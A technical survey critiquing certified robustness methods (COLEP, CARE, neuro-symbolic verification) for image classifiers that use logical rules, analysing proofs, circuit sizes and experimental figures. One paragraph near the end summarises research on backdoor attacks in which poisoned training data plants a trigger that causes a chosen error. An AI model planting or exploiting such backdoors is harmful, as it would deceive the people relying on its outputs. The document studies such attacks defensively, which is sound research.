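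COLEP uses a separate circuit for each type of knowledge. For the road signs, it uses three circuits, covering shape, border colour and content, with 28 rules in total. For CIFAR-10, it uses three circuits with 30 rules about category ("animal"), location ("in the sky") and features ("has wheels"). For AwA2, it uses four circuits with 187 rules about the animal's broader group, diet, appearance and fur colour. The final probability is the average of the circuits' outputs, weighted by their accuracy.

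Both the main text and the appendix give "speed limit implies square" as an example rule, which is wrong for this dataset because German speed-limit signs are round. The mistake would be harmless if Kang and colleagues derived each detector's training labels from the same list of rules, since the "square" detector would then have learned to recognize speed-limit signs and only its name would be wrong. If the detector learned from true shapes, the rule would lower the probability of every speed-limit sign.

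### How large the circuits get

Kang and colleagues present circuits as both exact and efficient. They contrast them with Markov logic networks, whose computation they describe as exponential, and with CARE, which uses an approximation. But a circuit's computation time is proportional to its number of nodes, so it is fast only if the circuit is small. The construction in their appendix has one product node for every truth assignment, so each added label doubles the circuit's size.

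Splitting the rules makes this manageable for road signs. The paper doesn't give the number of concepts, but suppose there are 13, as in the pipeline of Yang and colleagues. A single circuit for 12 signs and 13 concepts would need 2²⁵ product nodes, about 34 million. Three circuits for the same 12 signs, with four, four and five concepts, would need about 262,000 in total, or 128 times fewer.

Splitting doesn't solve the problem for AwA2, because every circuit still contains all 50 animals and so would have at least 2⁵⁰ product nodes, about 10¹⁵. Yet adding COLEP to a standard network reportedly raises the time for a forward pass only from 35.2 to 35.6 milliseconds, assuming the concept classifiers run in parallel. No graphics card could evaluate 10¹⁵ products in 0.4 milliseconds, so the experiment must have used a smaller calculation than the one in the appendix.

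A much smaller circuit exists for these rules. Within each type of knowledge, the attributes are disjoint, so an animal has at most one rule per circuit. Once the value of "grey fur" is fixed, the animals it concerns no longer affect one another, and their sum becomes a product of simple factors. Each attribute needs only two such products, so each AwA2 circuit needs about a hundred factors. This grouping, rather than the use of probabilistic circuits as such, makes exact and efficient inference possible.

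Averaging the circuits also weakens the rules. Suppose the shape, colour and content detectors all contradict the false stop sign label, each assigning a probability of 0 to the stop-sign feature it checks. Each circuit returns 0.67, so the average is also 0.67. A single Markov logic network with all three rules would multiply their effects and return 0.09. If only the shape detector contradicts the label, the equally weighted average is still 0.6 even with an absolute shape rule, because the other two circuits return 0.9.

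### Finding the worst case from the rules

To certify the corrected probability, COLEP first uses randomized smoothing to obtain an interval for each classifier's output. Theorem 1 then bounds the output of each circuit.

Let p again be the main classifier's probability of "stop sign". Let A be the total score of the worlds with a stop sign and B the total score of the worlds without one, in both cases leaving out the main classifier's own contribution. Then

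corrected odds = p/(1 − p) × A/B.

Every rule has an "if" side and a "then" side. Changing a label on the "then" side from false to true can satisfy a rule but never break one, and the reverse holds for a label on the "if" side. A and B therefore both rise with the probability of every "then" label and fall with the probability of every other "if" label. Kang and colleagues require each label to stay on the same side throughout a circuit, so its effect on A and B has the same direction in every rule.

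The lower limit of the corrected odds comes from setting p to its lower limit, A to its smallest value and B to its largest. A is smallest when the "then" labels are at their lower limits and the other "if" labels are at their upper limits, and B is largest with the opposite choice. Reversing all these choices gives the upper limit. COLEP therefore doesn't have to search every combination of interval endpoints, the number of which doubles with each classifier.

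Suppose smoothing bounds the probability of "stop sign" between 0.80 and 0.95 and that of "octagon" between 0.70 and 0.95. After the octagon rule is applied with weight 1.5, the probability of "stop sign" has a lower limit of 0.75, calculated from the two lower bounds, and an upper limit of about 0.95, calculated from the two upper bounds.

The bound is exact in this case because B doesn't depend on the octagon's probability. If several signs share a shape, B does depend on the shape's probability, and the theorem may use one value of it in A and another in B, although a real image produces only one. The loss can be small. If the main label's probability is at least 0.60, the shape's is between 0.60 and 0.90, and a rival sign of the same shape has a probability between 0.10 and 0.40, the exact lower limit is 0.51 and the theorem gives 0.50. Bounding each circuit separately and then averaging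 also loosens the bound somewhat, since the bounds for different circuits may correspond to different attacks.

Sampling adds another source of error. Kang and colleagues widen each interval to allow for it and raise the conformal threshold to cover the remaining risk. But they account for the failure of only one interval, and the corrected probability depends on the intervals of all the classifiers in the circuit. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the permitted failure probability among their classifiers.

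### A larger set or a lower coverage

COLEP offers two guarantees. The first, Theorem 2, keeps the 90% coverage by enlarging the sets. The calibration images remain unattacked, but each is assigned the worst score that any attack of size δ could give it, using Theorem 1. These scores produce a higher threshold. Coverage holds because a new image's score after the attack is at most the original image's worst-case score, which is exchangeable with those of the calibration images.

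Theorem 3 bounds how far coverage can fall if the standard prediction sets are left unchanged. The bound comes from counting the calibration images whose worst-case score is still at or below the ordinary threshold.

In an invented example, the score is one minus the label's probability. Ordinary calibration might give a threshold of 0.30, so a set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.70. If the worst-case scores give a threshold of 0.55, the enlarged set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.45 and keeps its 90% coverage. If 78% of the worst-case scores are at most 0.30, the standard set has 78% certified coverage. This figure is uncertain because the calibration set is finite, and the paper's correction for 973 images subtracts about 2.7 percentage points.

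Kang and colleagues prefer to compute the worst-case scores for the calibration images rather than for each new image, because the slow computation is then finished before the system goes into use.

### A gap in the coverage proof

The simple version above uses one threshold for the true label's score, but COLEP calibrates each label separately. For "stop sign", the correct answer for each calibration image is "yes" if it shows a stop sign and "no" otherwise, and COLEP sets a threshold that accepts the correct answer for 90% of the images. The final set contains every sign for which COLEP accepts "yes".

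For most images, the correct answer to "Is this a stop sign?" is "no", so the permitted 10% of errors can fall mainly on the real stop signs. The same can happen for every other sign. The paper's proof bounds the overall miss rate by the largest of the separate error rates, but missed stop signs and missed yield signs are different images, so their rates must be added. With 12 signs and an error rate of 10% each, the sum is 120%, so the bound gives no guarantee.

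The bound can fail for a classifier that ignores the image. Suppose the 12 signs are equally common and the classifier always gives each a probability of 1/12. COLEP's score for "yes" is 1 − (1 − u)p, where p is the label's probability and u is a random number between 0 and 1. The score for "no" replaces p with 1 − p. Calibration then gives a threshold of 0.95 for every sign. Each yes-or-no question has exactly 90% coverage, but the true sign is in the final set only 40% of the time.

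The certified coverage of Theorem 3 has the same problem, which gets worse as the number of labels grows. Suppose there are 50 equally common animals, the classifier is perfect, and an attack removes the true animal from every set but leaves the "no" answers unchanged. Because 98% of the answers about each animal are "no", the formula still gives a coverage of about 88%, although the actual coverage is zero. A certified figure close to 90% is therefore weaker evidence of a tight certificate than Kang and colleagues suggest.

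COLEP could avoid the gap by using ordinary conformal calibration, with one threshold for the true label's corrected score. Theorem 1 would still give the worst-case scores, and the usual ranking argument would hold. The published figures might change, because they come from calibrating each label separately.

### The theorems on when rules help

Theorems 4 and 5 compare COLEP with its main classifier alone. They describe each classifier by how often it gives the right answer with at least a certain confidence, separately for clean and attacked images, and each rule by how well it distinguishes labels. For example, the rule "stop sign implies octagon" would be useless if every sign in the dataset were an octagon.

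Kang and colleagues use these quantities to derive ε, the amount by which the rules move a label's probability in the right direction on average. By Theorem 5, the probability that COLEP is at least as accurate as the main classifier on n test images approaches 1 as nε² grows. If ε is 0.05 for every label and n is 1,000, that probability is at least 99.3%.

Theorem 4 makes a similar claim about coverage under attack when calibration uses clean images. It assumes that the main classifier is right on more than half of the clean images and less than half of the attacked ones. The probability that COLEP has higher coverage is then at least one minus the sum of two error terms. One term shrinks as the number of attacked images grows, and the other shrinks as the number of calibration images grows. Unless the rules improve the probabilities of clean images by at least 0.12 on average, the second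 term alone exceeds 1 with 973 calibration images, and the theorem guarantees nothing. An accurate classifier's outputs on clean images are usually already within 0.12 of the right answers, which leaves too little room for that improvement.

Both theorems also require ε to be positive whether the label is true or false. Preventive rules can't meet this condition because they never raise a label's probability, and COLEP does not rescale the labels' probabilities to sum to 1. In the paper's formula for true labels, preventive rules contribute zero or a negative amount. All the rules the paper lists for its experiments have the preventive form, with the main label on the "if" side, so the theorems don't appear to cover them.

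Permissive rules can make ε positive for true labels, but only if the classifiers are confident enough. With a weight of 1.5, the formula requires the product of the confidence levels of all connected labels to exceed 0.56. At a confidence of 0.9 each, that allows only five labels. (Like KEMLP's theorem, these results take the quality of the classifiers under attack as given.)

Preventive rules can still improve conformal sets, for a reason the theorems don't cover. The threshold adapts to the corrected probabilities, so a small drop in the true label's probability matters little if the probabilities of competing labels drop more. Suppose the main classifier gives the true sign 0.60 and a wrong sign 0.35, and the shape detectors give 0.90 for the true sign's shape and 0.05 for the wrong sign's. With rules of weight 1.5, the true sign falls to 0.58 and the wrong sign to 0.12. A threshold that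 accepts 0.58 can now exclude the wrong sign.

### Coverage and set size in the experiments

Kang and colleagues tested COLEP on road signs, CIFAR-10 and AwA2, with a nominal coverage of 90% and perturbations measured by the l2 norm. They used the same design and training noise for all networks, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

For the standard sets, Kang and colleagues report that COLEP's certified coverage exceeds RSCP's by up to 12% on road signs, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on AwA2. The paper gives the individual values only in bar charts, for perturbations of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.50. COLEP's lead is largest at 0.50. Because of the gap in the proof, COLEP's values in this comparison aren't proved lower limits.

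The standard deviation of the noise for these certificates was always twice the size of the perturbation, so it was 1.0 at a perturbation of 0.50. The attack therefore shifts each image by half a standard deviation in all three cases, and an output of 0.99 never falls below about 0.97. Larger perturbations are harder here only because the images are noisier. The larger gain at 0.50 suggests that rules help most when the main classifier performs poorly on noisy images, as in CARE's results for AwA2.

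The enlarged sets give a more direct comparison because their coverage and size are measured under attack and don't depend on the proof. The table shows results for perturbations of 0.25 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four strong attacks.

| Dataset | Possible labels | RSCP coverage | RSCP labels per set | COLEP coverage | COLEP labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 12 | 96.8% | 2.36 | 97.0% | 2.13 |
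| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.0% | 3.56 | 92.3% | 2.55 |
| AwA2 | 50 | 92.3% | 5.98 | 95.2% | 4.57 |

COLEP's sets are 10% smaller on road signs, 28% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 24% smaller on AwA2, and their coverage is slightly higher. This means that the corrected probabilities better distinguish the true label from other labels. Both methods cover more than the required 90%, as expected when the sets allow for a stronger attack than the one that occurs.

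COLEP's advantage on road signs also appears at other coverage levels. Under a gradient attack of size 0.25, COLEP's sets had 1.34 labels and RSCP's had 1.63 at a nominal coverage of 85%. At 95%, COLEP's had 2.53 and RSCP's had 2.96. At 90%, both methods' figures for this attack match their AutoAttack figures in every printed digit. Two different attacks are unlikely to give identical results, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

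The gradient attack on COLEP targets the main classifier and all the concept classifiers together, which makes it a fairer test than attacking the main classifier alone. Kang and colleagues call it adaptive, but it has the same weakness as the joint attack on CARE, because it pushes each classifier away from its own correct answer and does not follow the gradient through the circuits. The attack on RSCP can also use its whole budget on one network. Kang and colleagues don't say which of COLEP's networks AutoAttack targeted.

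The slides give different figures for the gradient attack on road signs. COLEP's coverage was 95.1% at perturbation size 0.125, 93.2% at 0.25 and 88.0% at 0.50, compared with 83.1%, 75.0% and 54.8% for a smoothed conformal method. It is unclear from the slides whether these figures are for standard or enlarged sets. The 88.0% is below the level that Theorem 2 guarantees for sets enlarged for that perturbation. Using standard sets would explain the shortfall, but 95.1% under attack would then be surprisingly high for a system with 90% coverage on clean images.

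Kang and colleagues also tested each type of knowledge separately. Colour rules helped most on road signs and location rules helped most on CIFAR-10, but using all the rules together worked better than using any one type. They attribute the differences between types to detector accuracy, since networks learn colours more easily than shapes. They don't compare COLEP with a system that has the same concept classifiers but no rules, so the smaller prediction sets could come partly from the extra networks and labels.

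### Stronger methods without rules

RSCP is now a weak baseline. Its original guarantee did not account for the error from estimating an average with a limited number of noisy copies. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) corrected this, and Kang and colleagues applied the correction to their baseline. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the corrected method often returns trivial sets, which contain nearly every label. The paper that introduced the correction therefore also proposed two ways to reduce set size, by transforming the scores after training or by training the network to produce smaller sets. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes the reduction as significant.

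Other methods replace RSCP's uniform margin with tighter bounds. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) bounds the worst-case change of each score more closely, which gives smaller prediction sets. It also covers discrete data and attackers who alter the calibration set.

*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) greatly reduced the computation required. For each label, a noisy copy of an image passes if the label's score reaches a threshold. Calibration might choose the threshold so that, for 90% of the images, at least 60% of the copies pass for the true label. If an attack shifts the image by half a standard deviation of the noise, the smoothing formula guarantees that at least about 40% of the copies still pass. The robust set therefore contains every label for which at least 40% of the copies pass. This bound is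 calculated once for all images, and 150 copies per image are enough on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10,000 for earlier methods and 100,000 in COLEP's certificates. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy per image.

Some methods avoid smoothing. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* uses programs that compute bounds on a network's outputs, so it isn't limited to the l2 norm. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change, and derives the worst-case scores from that limit.

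All of these methods change how the worst-case score is bounded, while COLEP's rules change the probabilities used to compute the score, so the two could be combined. For example, a system could add noise to the image, run every classifier and circuit on the noisy copy, and apply the single binary certificate to the corrected probabilities, much as CARE smooths its whole pipeline. This system would not need Theorem 1, and the ordinary coverage proof would apply. Kang and colleagues compared COLEP only with standard conformal prediction and RSCP, so it is unknown whether the rules would still make the sets smaller if added to one of the newer methods.

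## Formal verification of networks joined to probabilistic logic

The earlier systems' image certificates all rely on randomized smoothing. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) instead calculate bounds from the trained networks' weights and carry them through the logical rules. This involves no sampling, so the guarantee isn't statistical, and it applies to the trained networks themselves rather than to their average over noise.

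CARE, COLEP and the pipeline of Yang and colleagues add rules to a classifier to make it more robust, whereas Manginas and colleagues take a system whose answer already depends on logic and check whether a perturbation can change that answer.

In such a system, one or more networks estimate the probabilities of concepts in the input, such as "the first digit is a 3". A logical formula defines the answer. The system adds the probabilities of all the worlds in which the formula is true, which is called weighted model counting. Unlike a Markov logic network, the system treats its rules as absolute and does not divide by a partition function. It also has no separate main classifier for the rules to correct.

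Verification aims to find how low and how high an answer's probability can go if no pixel value changes by more than ε, which is a limit on the l∞ norm of the change. A yes-or-no answer is robust if its lowest possible probability exceeds 0.5. With several possible answers, the lowest possible probability of the correct one must exceed the highest possible probability of every other.

### Carrying bounds through the network and the circuit

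Interval bound propagation starts with an interval for every pixel and calculates an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. For example, if a neuron subtracts one pixel's value from twice another's, and each pixel can change by 0.01, the neuron's value can change by up to 0.03. The last layer gives an interval for each concept's probability.

The intervals contain every value that can occur, so they never produce a false certificate. But they don't capture which values can occur together. If a network subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from itself, the result is always 0, while interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate across layers, so the method may fail to certify a robust input.

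Manginas and colleagues compile the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, much like COLEP's probabilistic circuits. They attach this circuit to the networks' outputs and export the whole system in ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks. Existing network verifiers can then process the logic as if it were a few more layers.

Here is an invented example with two digits. The first image shows a 3 that the network might mistake for a 5, and the second shows a 5 that it might mistake for a 3. Let q be the probability that the first digit is a 3 and s the probability that the second is a 5, with all other digits ruled out. The sum is 8 if both readings are correct or both are wrong, so

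P(sum is 8) = qs + (1 − q)(1 − s).

Suppose an attack can move q and s anywhere between 0.80 and 0.95. Interval arithmetic bounds the first product between 0.640 and 0.903 and the second between 0.003 and 0.040, so the total lies between about 0.64 and 0.94. The lower limit is too low because it uses q = 0.80 in the first product and q = 0.95 in the second. Calculating the total at all four combinations of the endpoints gives the exact range, 0.68 to 0.905. Either range is good enough here, because neither of the other possible sums, 6 and 10, can have a probability above 0.19.

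Linear relaxation, a tighter method, bounds each neuron by linear functions of the original pixels, so opposing effects of the same pixel can cancel. This could be especially useful for a system with several networks. If the pixel changes that fool an octagon detector make a text detector more confident, a bound over the combined graph could show that no single perturbation fools both. Yang and colleagues and COLEP bound each classifier separately, so their certificates can't account for such opposing effects.

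Manginas and colleagues used plain intervals in their experiments and left tighter bounds for future work. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* reports certified perturbations up to 3.31 times as large as those of related methods. However, its guarantees are probabilistic, so it loses one advantage that deterministic verification has over smoothing.

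### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

In the two-digit example, checking the four combinations of endpoints was enough. This works for any such circuit because its output changes linearly with each input when the others stay fixed, so the lowest and highest outputs occur with every input at one end of its interval. But n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations of endpoints, so six digits with ten probabilities each give 60 inputs and 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸.

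Before compilation, each combination also requires its own weighted count over all the worlds. That count alone is #P-hard, like computing a partition function. An exact verifier must repeat it for each candidate while searching for the worst combination.

The complexity class NP^PP describes this kind of problem. It combines NP, which contains questions about whether some choice passes a quick check, with PP, which contains questions about whether more than half of all possibilities satisfy a condition. In its standard problem, E-MAJSAT, the task is to decide whether some of a formula's variables can be set so that most settings of the remaining variables make the formula true. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* proves that E-MAJSAT is NP^PP-complete, meaning that it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

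The verification problem includes E-MAJSAT as a special case. E-MAJSAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of a formula's choice variables makes the formula true for more than half of the settings of its other variables. In the encoding, each choice variable has a probability between 0 and 1, and every other variable has a probability of 0.5. If each choice variable's probability is set to 0 or 1, the formula's probability is the share of the other variables' settings that make it true. The formula's maximum probability therefore exceeds 0.5 exactly when such a setting of the choice variables exists.

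A #P-hardness result concerns only the counting. Even if a computer could count instantly, it would still have to search over combinations of endpoints. Compiling a set of rules into a circuit does the hard counting once, after which the circuit evaluates each combination quickly. Finding the worst combination for each new image is still NP-hard.

The preprint describes exact bound computation as NP^#P-hard, while the conference version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), describes a decision version of the problem as NP^PP-complete. Monniaux (2022), in *NP^#P = ∃PP and other remarks about maximized counting*, shows that the two classes are equal. The conference version therefore gives the same lower bound on difficulty and adds that the decision version belongs to the class.

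These results describe the worst case over all possible rules. COLEP avoids the search by requiring each label to stay on one side of its rules. *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gutierrez, 2026) finds a similar combination of search and counting in games between agents that use networks and logic. Checking that no player can do better by changing strategy is coNP^PP-complete, where "co" means that the task is to determine whether no such change exists. Certifying robustness has the same form, since it requires showing that no combination of endpoints changes the answer.

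### Verifying sums of handwritten digits

The first experiment used a network with two convolutional and two linear layers that classifies single MNIST digits with 98% accuracy. The rules of addition turned its outputs into a probability for each possible sum. Manginas and colleagues tested sums of two to six digits and used each of the 10,000 test images once per setting. They allowed pixel changes of up to 0.0001, 0.001 or 0.01.

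Their own method used intervals throughout. A hybrid method used the same intervals for the network but ran Gurobi, an optimization program, to find exact bounds through the logic. The table shows results for pixel changes of up to 0.001. The intervals are for the probability of the correct sum, averaged over the test set.

| Digits | Interval, own method | Verified, own method | Interval, hybrid | Verified, hybrid |
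|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.982 | 90.60% | 0.871–0.981 | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.974 | 86.11% | 0.815–0.972 | 86.17% |
| 4 | 0.763–0.965 | 81.21% | 0.764–0.962 | 81.33% |
| 5 | 0.716–0.958 | 76.67% | 0.731–0.928 | 78.31% |

Exact reasoning through the logic adds at most 1.64 percentage points. Most of the correct sum's probability usually comes from one product, in which every digit is correct, and intervals bound a single product exactly. This probably explains why the looser method loses so little here. (The percentages for four and five digits aren't possible for complete test sets of 2,500 and 2,000 sums, so these rows may cover fewer examples.)

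The hybrid method takes far longer as the number of digits grows. Each setting had a limit of 72 hours. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, the hybrid verified no sums of five or six digits in that time. With changes of up to 0.001, it finished fewer than 5% of the six-digit sums. The interval method completed all 15 settings on a single processor thread, while Gurobi could use up to 1,024.

Manginas and colleagues also tried Marabou, an exact solver used by several earlier systems that verify networks together with logical conditions. Marabou couldn't process the complete system because it doesn't support some of the necessary operations, including the one that turns the network's outputs into probabilities. Checking the digit network alone took an average of 314 seconds per image.

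The experiment can't compare results with and without rules, because the network alone doesn't output a sum, but the figures suggest that addition makes certification harder. If each digit had a 95.18% chance of being certifiable, independently of the others, the share of certifiable sums would be 90.6% for two digits, 86.2% for three, 82.1% for four and 78.1% for five. These values are close to the hybrid results. The sum seems to be certifiable only when every digit is, because any combination of digits is valid in addition, so the rules can't reveal a misread digit. The logic could correct mistakes only if the system had redundant information, such as a check digit.

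### A safety rule for driving

The second experiment used ROAD-R, a set of 22 dashcam videos with labels for road events. Manginas and colleagues took a frame every two seconds and kept 3,143 that fitted their rules. They trained two six-layer networks on 80% of these frames. One detects red lights and cars in front with 97.2% accuracy, and the other chooses between accelerating and braking with 96.3% accuracy.

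The safety rule is that a red light or a car in front implies braking. A second rule says that the vehicle must either accelerate or brake, but not both. The compiled circuit gives the probability that both rules hold:

P(rules hold) = P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front)).

For example, probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front give 0.724. A frame counts as verified if this probability stays above 0.5 under every allowed perturbation.

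The interval method verified 96.82% of the test frames for pixel changes of up to 0.00001, 92.68% for 0.00005 and 82.64% for 0.0001. The share fell to 6.21% at 0.0005 and to zero at 0.001. Each frame took about 0.09 seconds at every perturbation size. The hybrid method gave nearly identical results because the circuit is small and most of the looseness comes from the networks.

These perturbations are very small. Ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the experiment used that scale, the largest perturbation was about a quarter of one step. Manginas and colleagues trained the networks in the usual way and expect that training designed for verification would let the system be verified against much larger perturbations. They report no attack on the system, so it is unclear how many of the unverified frames an attacker could alter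 in a way that changes the result.

Smoothing can certify larger changes, at least for networks trained with noise. Each frame has 230,400 pixel values, so changing all of them by 0.001 gives an l2 norm of 0.48. This is within the radius of 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues certified about half of their ImageNet photographs. The images and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that plain intervals are a poor choice for networks of this size that have had no special training.

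The verified property is also weaker than safe driving. Suppose the networks assign probabilities of 0.7 to "red light", 0.7 to "accelerate" and 0 to a car in front. The formula gives 0.51, so the frame passes even though the more likely outputs break the safety rule. Because the rules compare only the networks' outputs with each other, an attack that hides a red light from the detector and makes the other network output "accelerate" can pass with a probability of 1. A system that always brakes also passes every time.

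### Later work on neuro-symbolic guarantees

Experiments on backdoor attacks reveal the same weakness. In these attacks, the attacker alters the training data so that a hidden trigger in the input causes a chosen error. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) tests systems that combine networks with logic on four reasoning tasks. The logic can reject the chosen error if that error contradicts the rules, but the system remains vulnerable to errors that satisfy them. The network learns the trigger in both cases. These results are attack measurements rather than certificates, but they support the view that protection depends on which errors the rules exclude.

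Rules may also fail to determine what a concept means. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a test for whether the rules allow only one correspondence between a network's concepts and their intended labels. The driving rules allow more than one, because swapping "red light" and "car in front" leaves the formula unchanged. A detector that always mistook each for the other would therefore receive the same certificate.

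Other recent work provides different guarantees. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) introduces COCOCO, a method for building small conformal prediction sets that agree with the rules. Unlike COLEP, it aims at ordinary coverage and doesn't bound the effect of a worst-case perturbation. *Position* (2026) argues for systems in which a network proposes an answer and an exact checker accepts it only if it satisfies the stated constraints. An accepted answer is then valid for the problem as written, but a small change to an image could still change the problem the network writes down.

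Formal verification is also spreading to control systems that contain neural networks. *Vancomycert* (2026) is a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, and *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) connects such systems to programs that check mathematical proofs.

The size of the compiled circuit still limits verification with probabilistic logic, since Manginas and colleagues assume that compilation finishes. AIhub's *learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes a way to stop compilation early and still obtain two smaller circuits, which give a lower and an upper bound on the weighted count. The researchers developed it for learning probabilities from data, but a verifier could use the lower-bound circuit in the same way as a complete one, provided its bound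 holds for every probability the attacker can produce. If that circuit's output stayed above 0.5 throughout the networks' intervals, the true probability would too.

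## How the systems compare and where the gain comes from

The systems incorporate rules into their certificates in three ways. Yang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues bound each classifier's output separately, then propagate the intervals through the rules. Zhang and colleagues smooth the whole pipeline, from the noisy image to the corrected label. Manginas and colleagues calculate bounds from the networks' weights, without adding noise.

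| | Separate intervals | Smoothing the whole pipeline | Deterministic bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Limits on the corrected probability, with a small chance of error | The main label stays the same, with a small chance of error | Limits on the answer's probability, with certainty |
| Main loss | Assumes every classifier's worst case at once | Stops at the sampling limit; the answer may break the rules | Ignores which values can occur together, in every layer |
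| Cost | 5.39 seconds per road sign with 25 classifiers | 114 networks on 10,000 copies of each animal photograph | 0.09 seconds per driving frame |
| Size of change | 75.5% of road signs at l2 norm 0.50 | 61.8% of animals at l2 norm 2.0 | 82.6% of frames at 0.0001 per pixel value, none at 0.001 |

The perturbation sizes in the last row use different norms. An AwA2 photograph has 150,528 pixel values, so changing each by 0.005 gives an l2 norm of about 2. At radius 2.0, CARE's certificate covers per-pixel changes about 50 times as large as the 0.0001 in the driving experiment. The tasks differ, and only CARE's networks were trained with noise, so we don't know how much of this gap comes from the certification method.

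### What separate intervals lose

With separate intervals, the attacker may choose the worst value for each classifier, even though a single changed image would have to produce all of those values. Suppose three networks each classify 90% of noisy copies correctly, their errors are independent, and the system takes the majority answer. An attack of size 1.28σ could lower each network's share of correct answers to 50%. The majority would then be right only half the time, so the certified radius is 1.28σ, the same as for one network.

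If the system instead takes the majority vote on each noisy copy and then counts the results, it is right on 97.2% of copies, which gives a certified radius of 1.91σ. When each classifier gets its own interval, a concept classifier helps mainly by being more reliable than the main classifier. When the whole pipeline is smoothed, it can also help by making its mistakes on different copies than the other classifiers do.

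The second loss in Yang and colleagues' method comes from the arithmetic. The corrected probability is the total score of the worlds where the main label is true, divided by the total score of all worlds. They bound the numerator and denominator separately. Done carelessly, this would let the octagon detector take its lowest value in the numerator and its highest value in the denominator.

To limit this error, they add the same term to the logarithms of both totals: a number λ times the change in a classifier's output, with a separate λ for each classifier. The terms cancel if the top and bottom use the same change. Every choice of λ gives a valid bound, so a program can try many and keep the tightest. The search covers only values of at least 0 or at most −1, because the extremes then always lie at the ends of the intervals. (This property holds if changes are measured in log odds, although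 the paper states it for changes in probability.)

In the COLEP section's example, "stop sign" had a probability between 0.80 and 0.95, "octagon" had one between 0.70 and 0.95, and the octagon rule had weight 1.5. The exact lower limit for "stop sign" is 0.75. Bounding the top and bottom gives 0.03 with every λ at zero and 0.70 with the best permitted values of λ. In the paper's own stop-sign example, the exact limit is 0.79 and the same method gives 0.71, which may be why the paper prints 0.7.

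Yang and colleagues proved that certifying a Markov logic network's robustness is at least as hard as inference, because a fast way to decide whether the network is robust would also give a fast way to estimate its probabilities. CARE avoids this problem by certifying the graph network's answers, whether or not they match the Markov logic network's exact ones.

### Why the published results don't rank the methods

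Road signs are the only dataset on which both Yang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues report certified accuracy in detail. Both used the same 12 signs, network design and kind of training noise, yet their baselines without rules differ in certified accuracy by more than the rules add in either paper.

| Setting | Yang and colleagues, without → with rules | Zhang and colleagues, without → with rules |
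|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, radius 0.50 | 71.6 → 74.0 | 78.6 → 79.0 |
| σ = 0.50, radius 1.00 | 61.7 → 62.5 | 53.3 → 55.3 |

The right-hand column uses the version of CARE whose main classifier was trained with noise alone, as its baseline was. The baselines differ by 7.0 points in the first row and by 8.4 points in the opposite direction in the second, while the rules add at most 2.4 points.

The choice of test images explains some of this. Zhang and colleagues ran certification on 486 of the 3,888 test images, so each of their figures has a standard error of about two points. Training probably explains more, since Yang and colleagues trained each network for about 670 passes through the data, compared with 150 for Zhang and colleagues. Ordinary training choices can easily produce a gain of one or two points on road signs, so we can't tell from the two papers which certificate works better.

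### More networks, more labels or more rules

The gains on animal photographs are too large for this objection to apply, but they could come from several parts of the system. CARE adds concept classifiers, the labels to train them, the rules, and a graph network to combine the outputs. To see which parts produce the gains, Zhang and colleagues ran several ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system.

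The table shows certified accuracy on AwA2 at σ = 0.50, the only noise level at which large ensembles were tested. Every version of CARE in the table uses a main classifier trained with noise alone. The network counts are based on the assumption that each concept has its own network.

| System | Networks | No perturbation | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main classifier alone | 1 | 75.6 | 46.2 | 21.2 |
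| Ensemble without concepts | 30 | 76.8 | 48.2 | 23.4 |
| Linear classifier on all outputs | 114 | 69.6 | 49.4 | 27.2 |
| CARE, 10 concepts | 11 | 79.2 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| CARE, 30 concepts | 31 | 85.0 | 53.6 | 28.2 |
| CARE, 50 concepts | 51 | 88.0 | 58.2 | 29.0 |
| CARE, 70 concepts | 71 | 89.0 | 60.4 | 31.6 |
| CARE, all 113 concepts | 114 | 91.2 | 66.4 | 34.6 |

The number of networks can't explain the gain. An ensemble of 30 networks is at most 2.2 points better than a single network at these radii, and at most 2.2 points better than an ensemble of 3 at any radius. CARE with 30 concepts uses almost the same number of networks as the larger ensemble but beats it by 8.2 points on unperturbed images and by 5.4 at radius 1.0. Networks that learn the same 50 labels from the same photographs probably misclassify many of the same noisy copies, so averaging their outputs corrects few errors.

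Accuracy rises with each increase in the number of concepts. At σ = 1.00 and radius 2.0, it goes from 22.8% with none to 29.2% with 10, 49.0% with 50 and 61.0% with all 113. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the additional rules. But each added concept also brings a new network and new training labels, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the rules, networks and labels.

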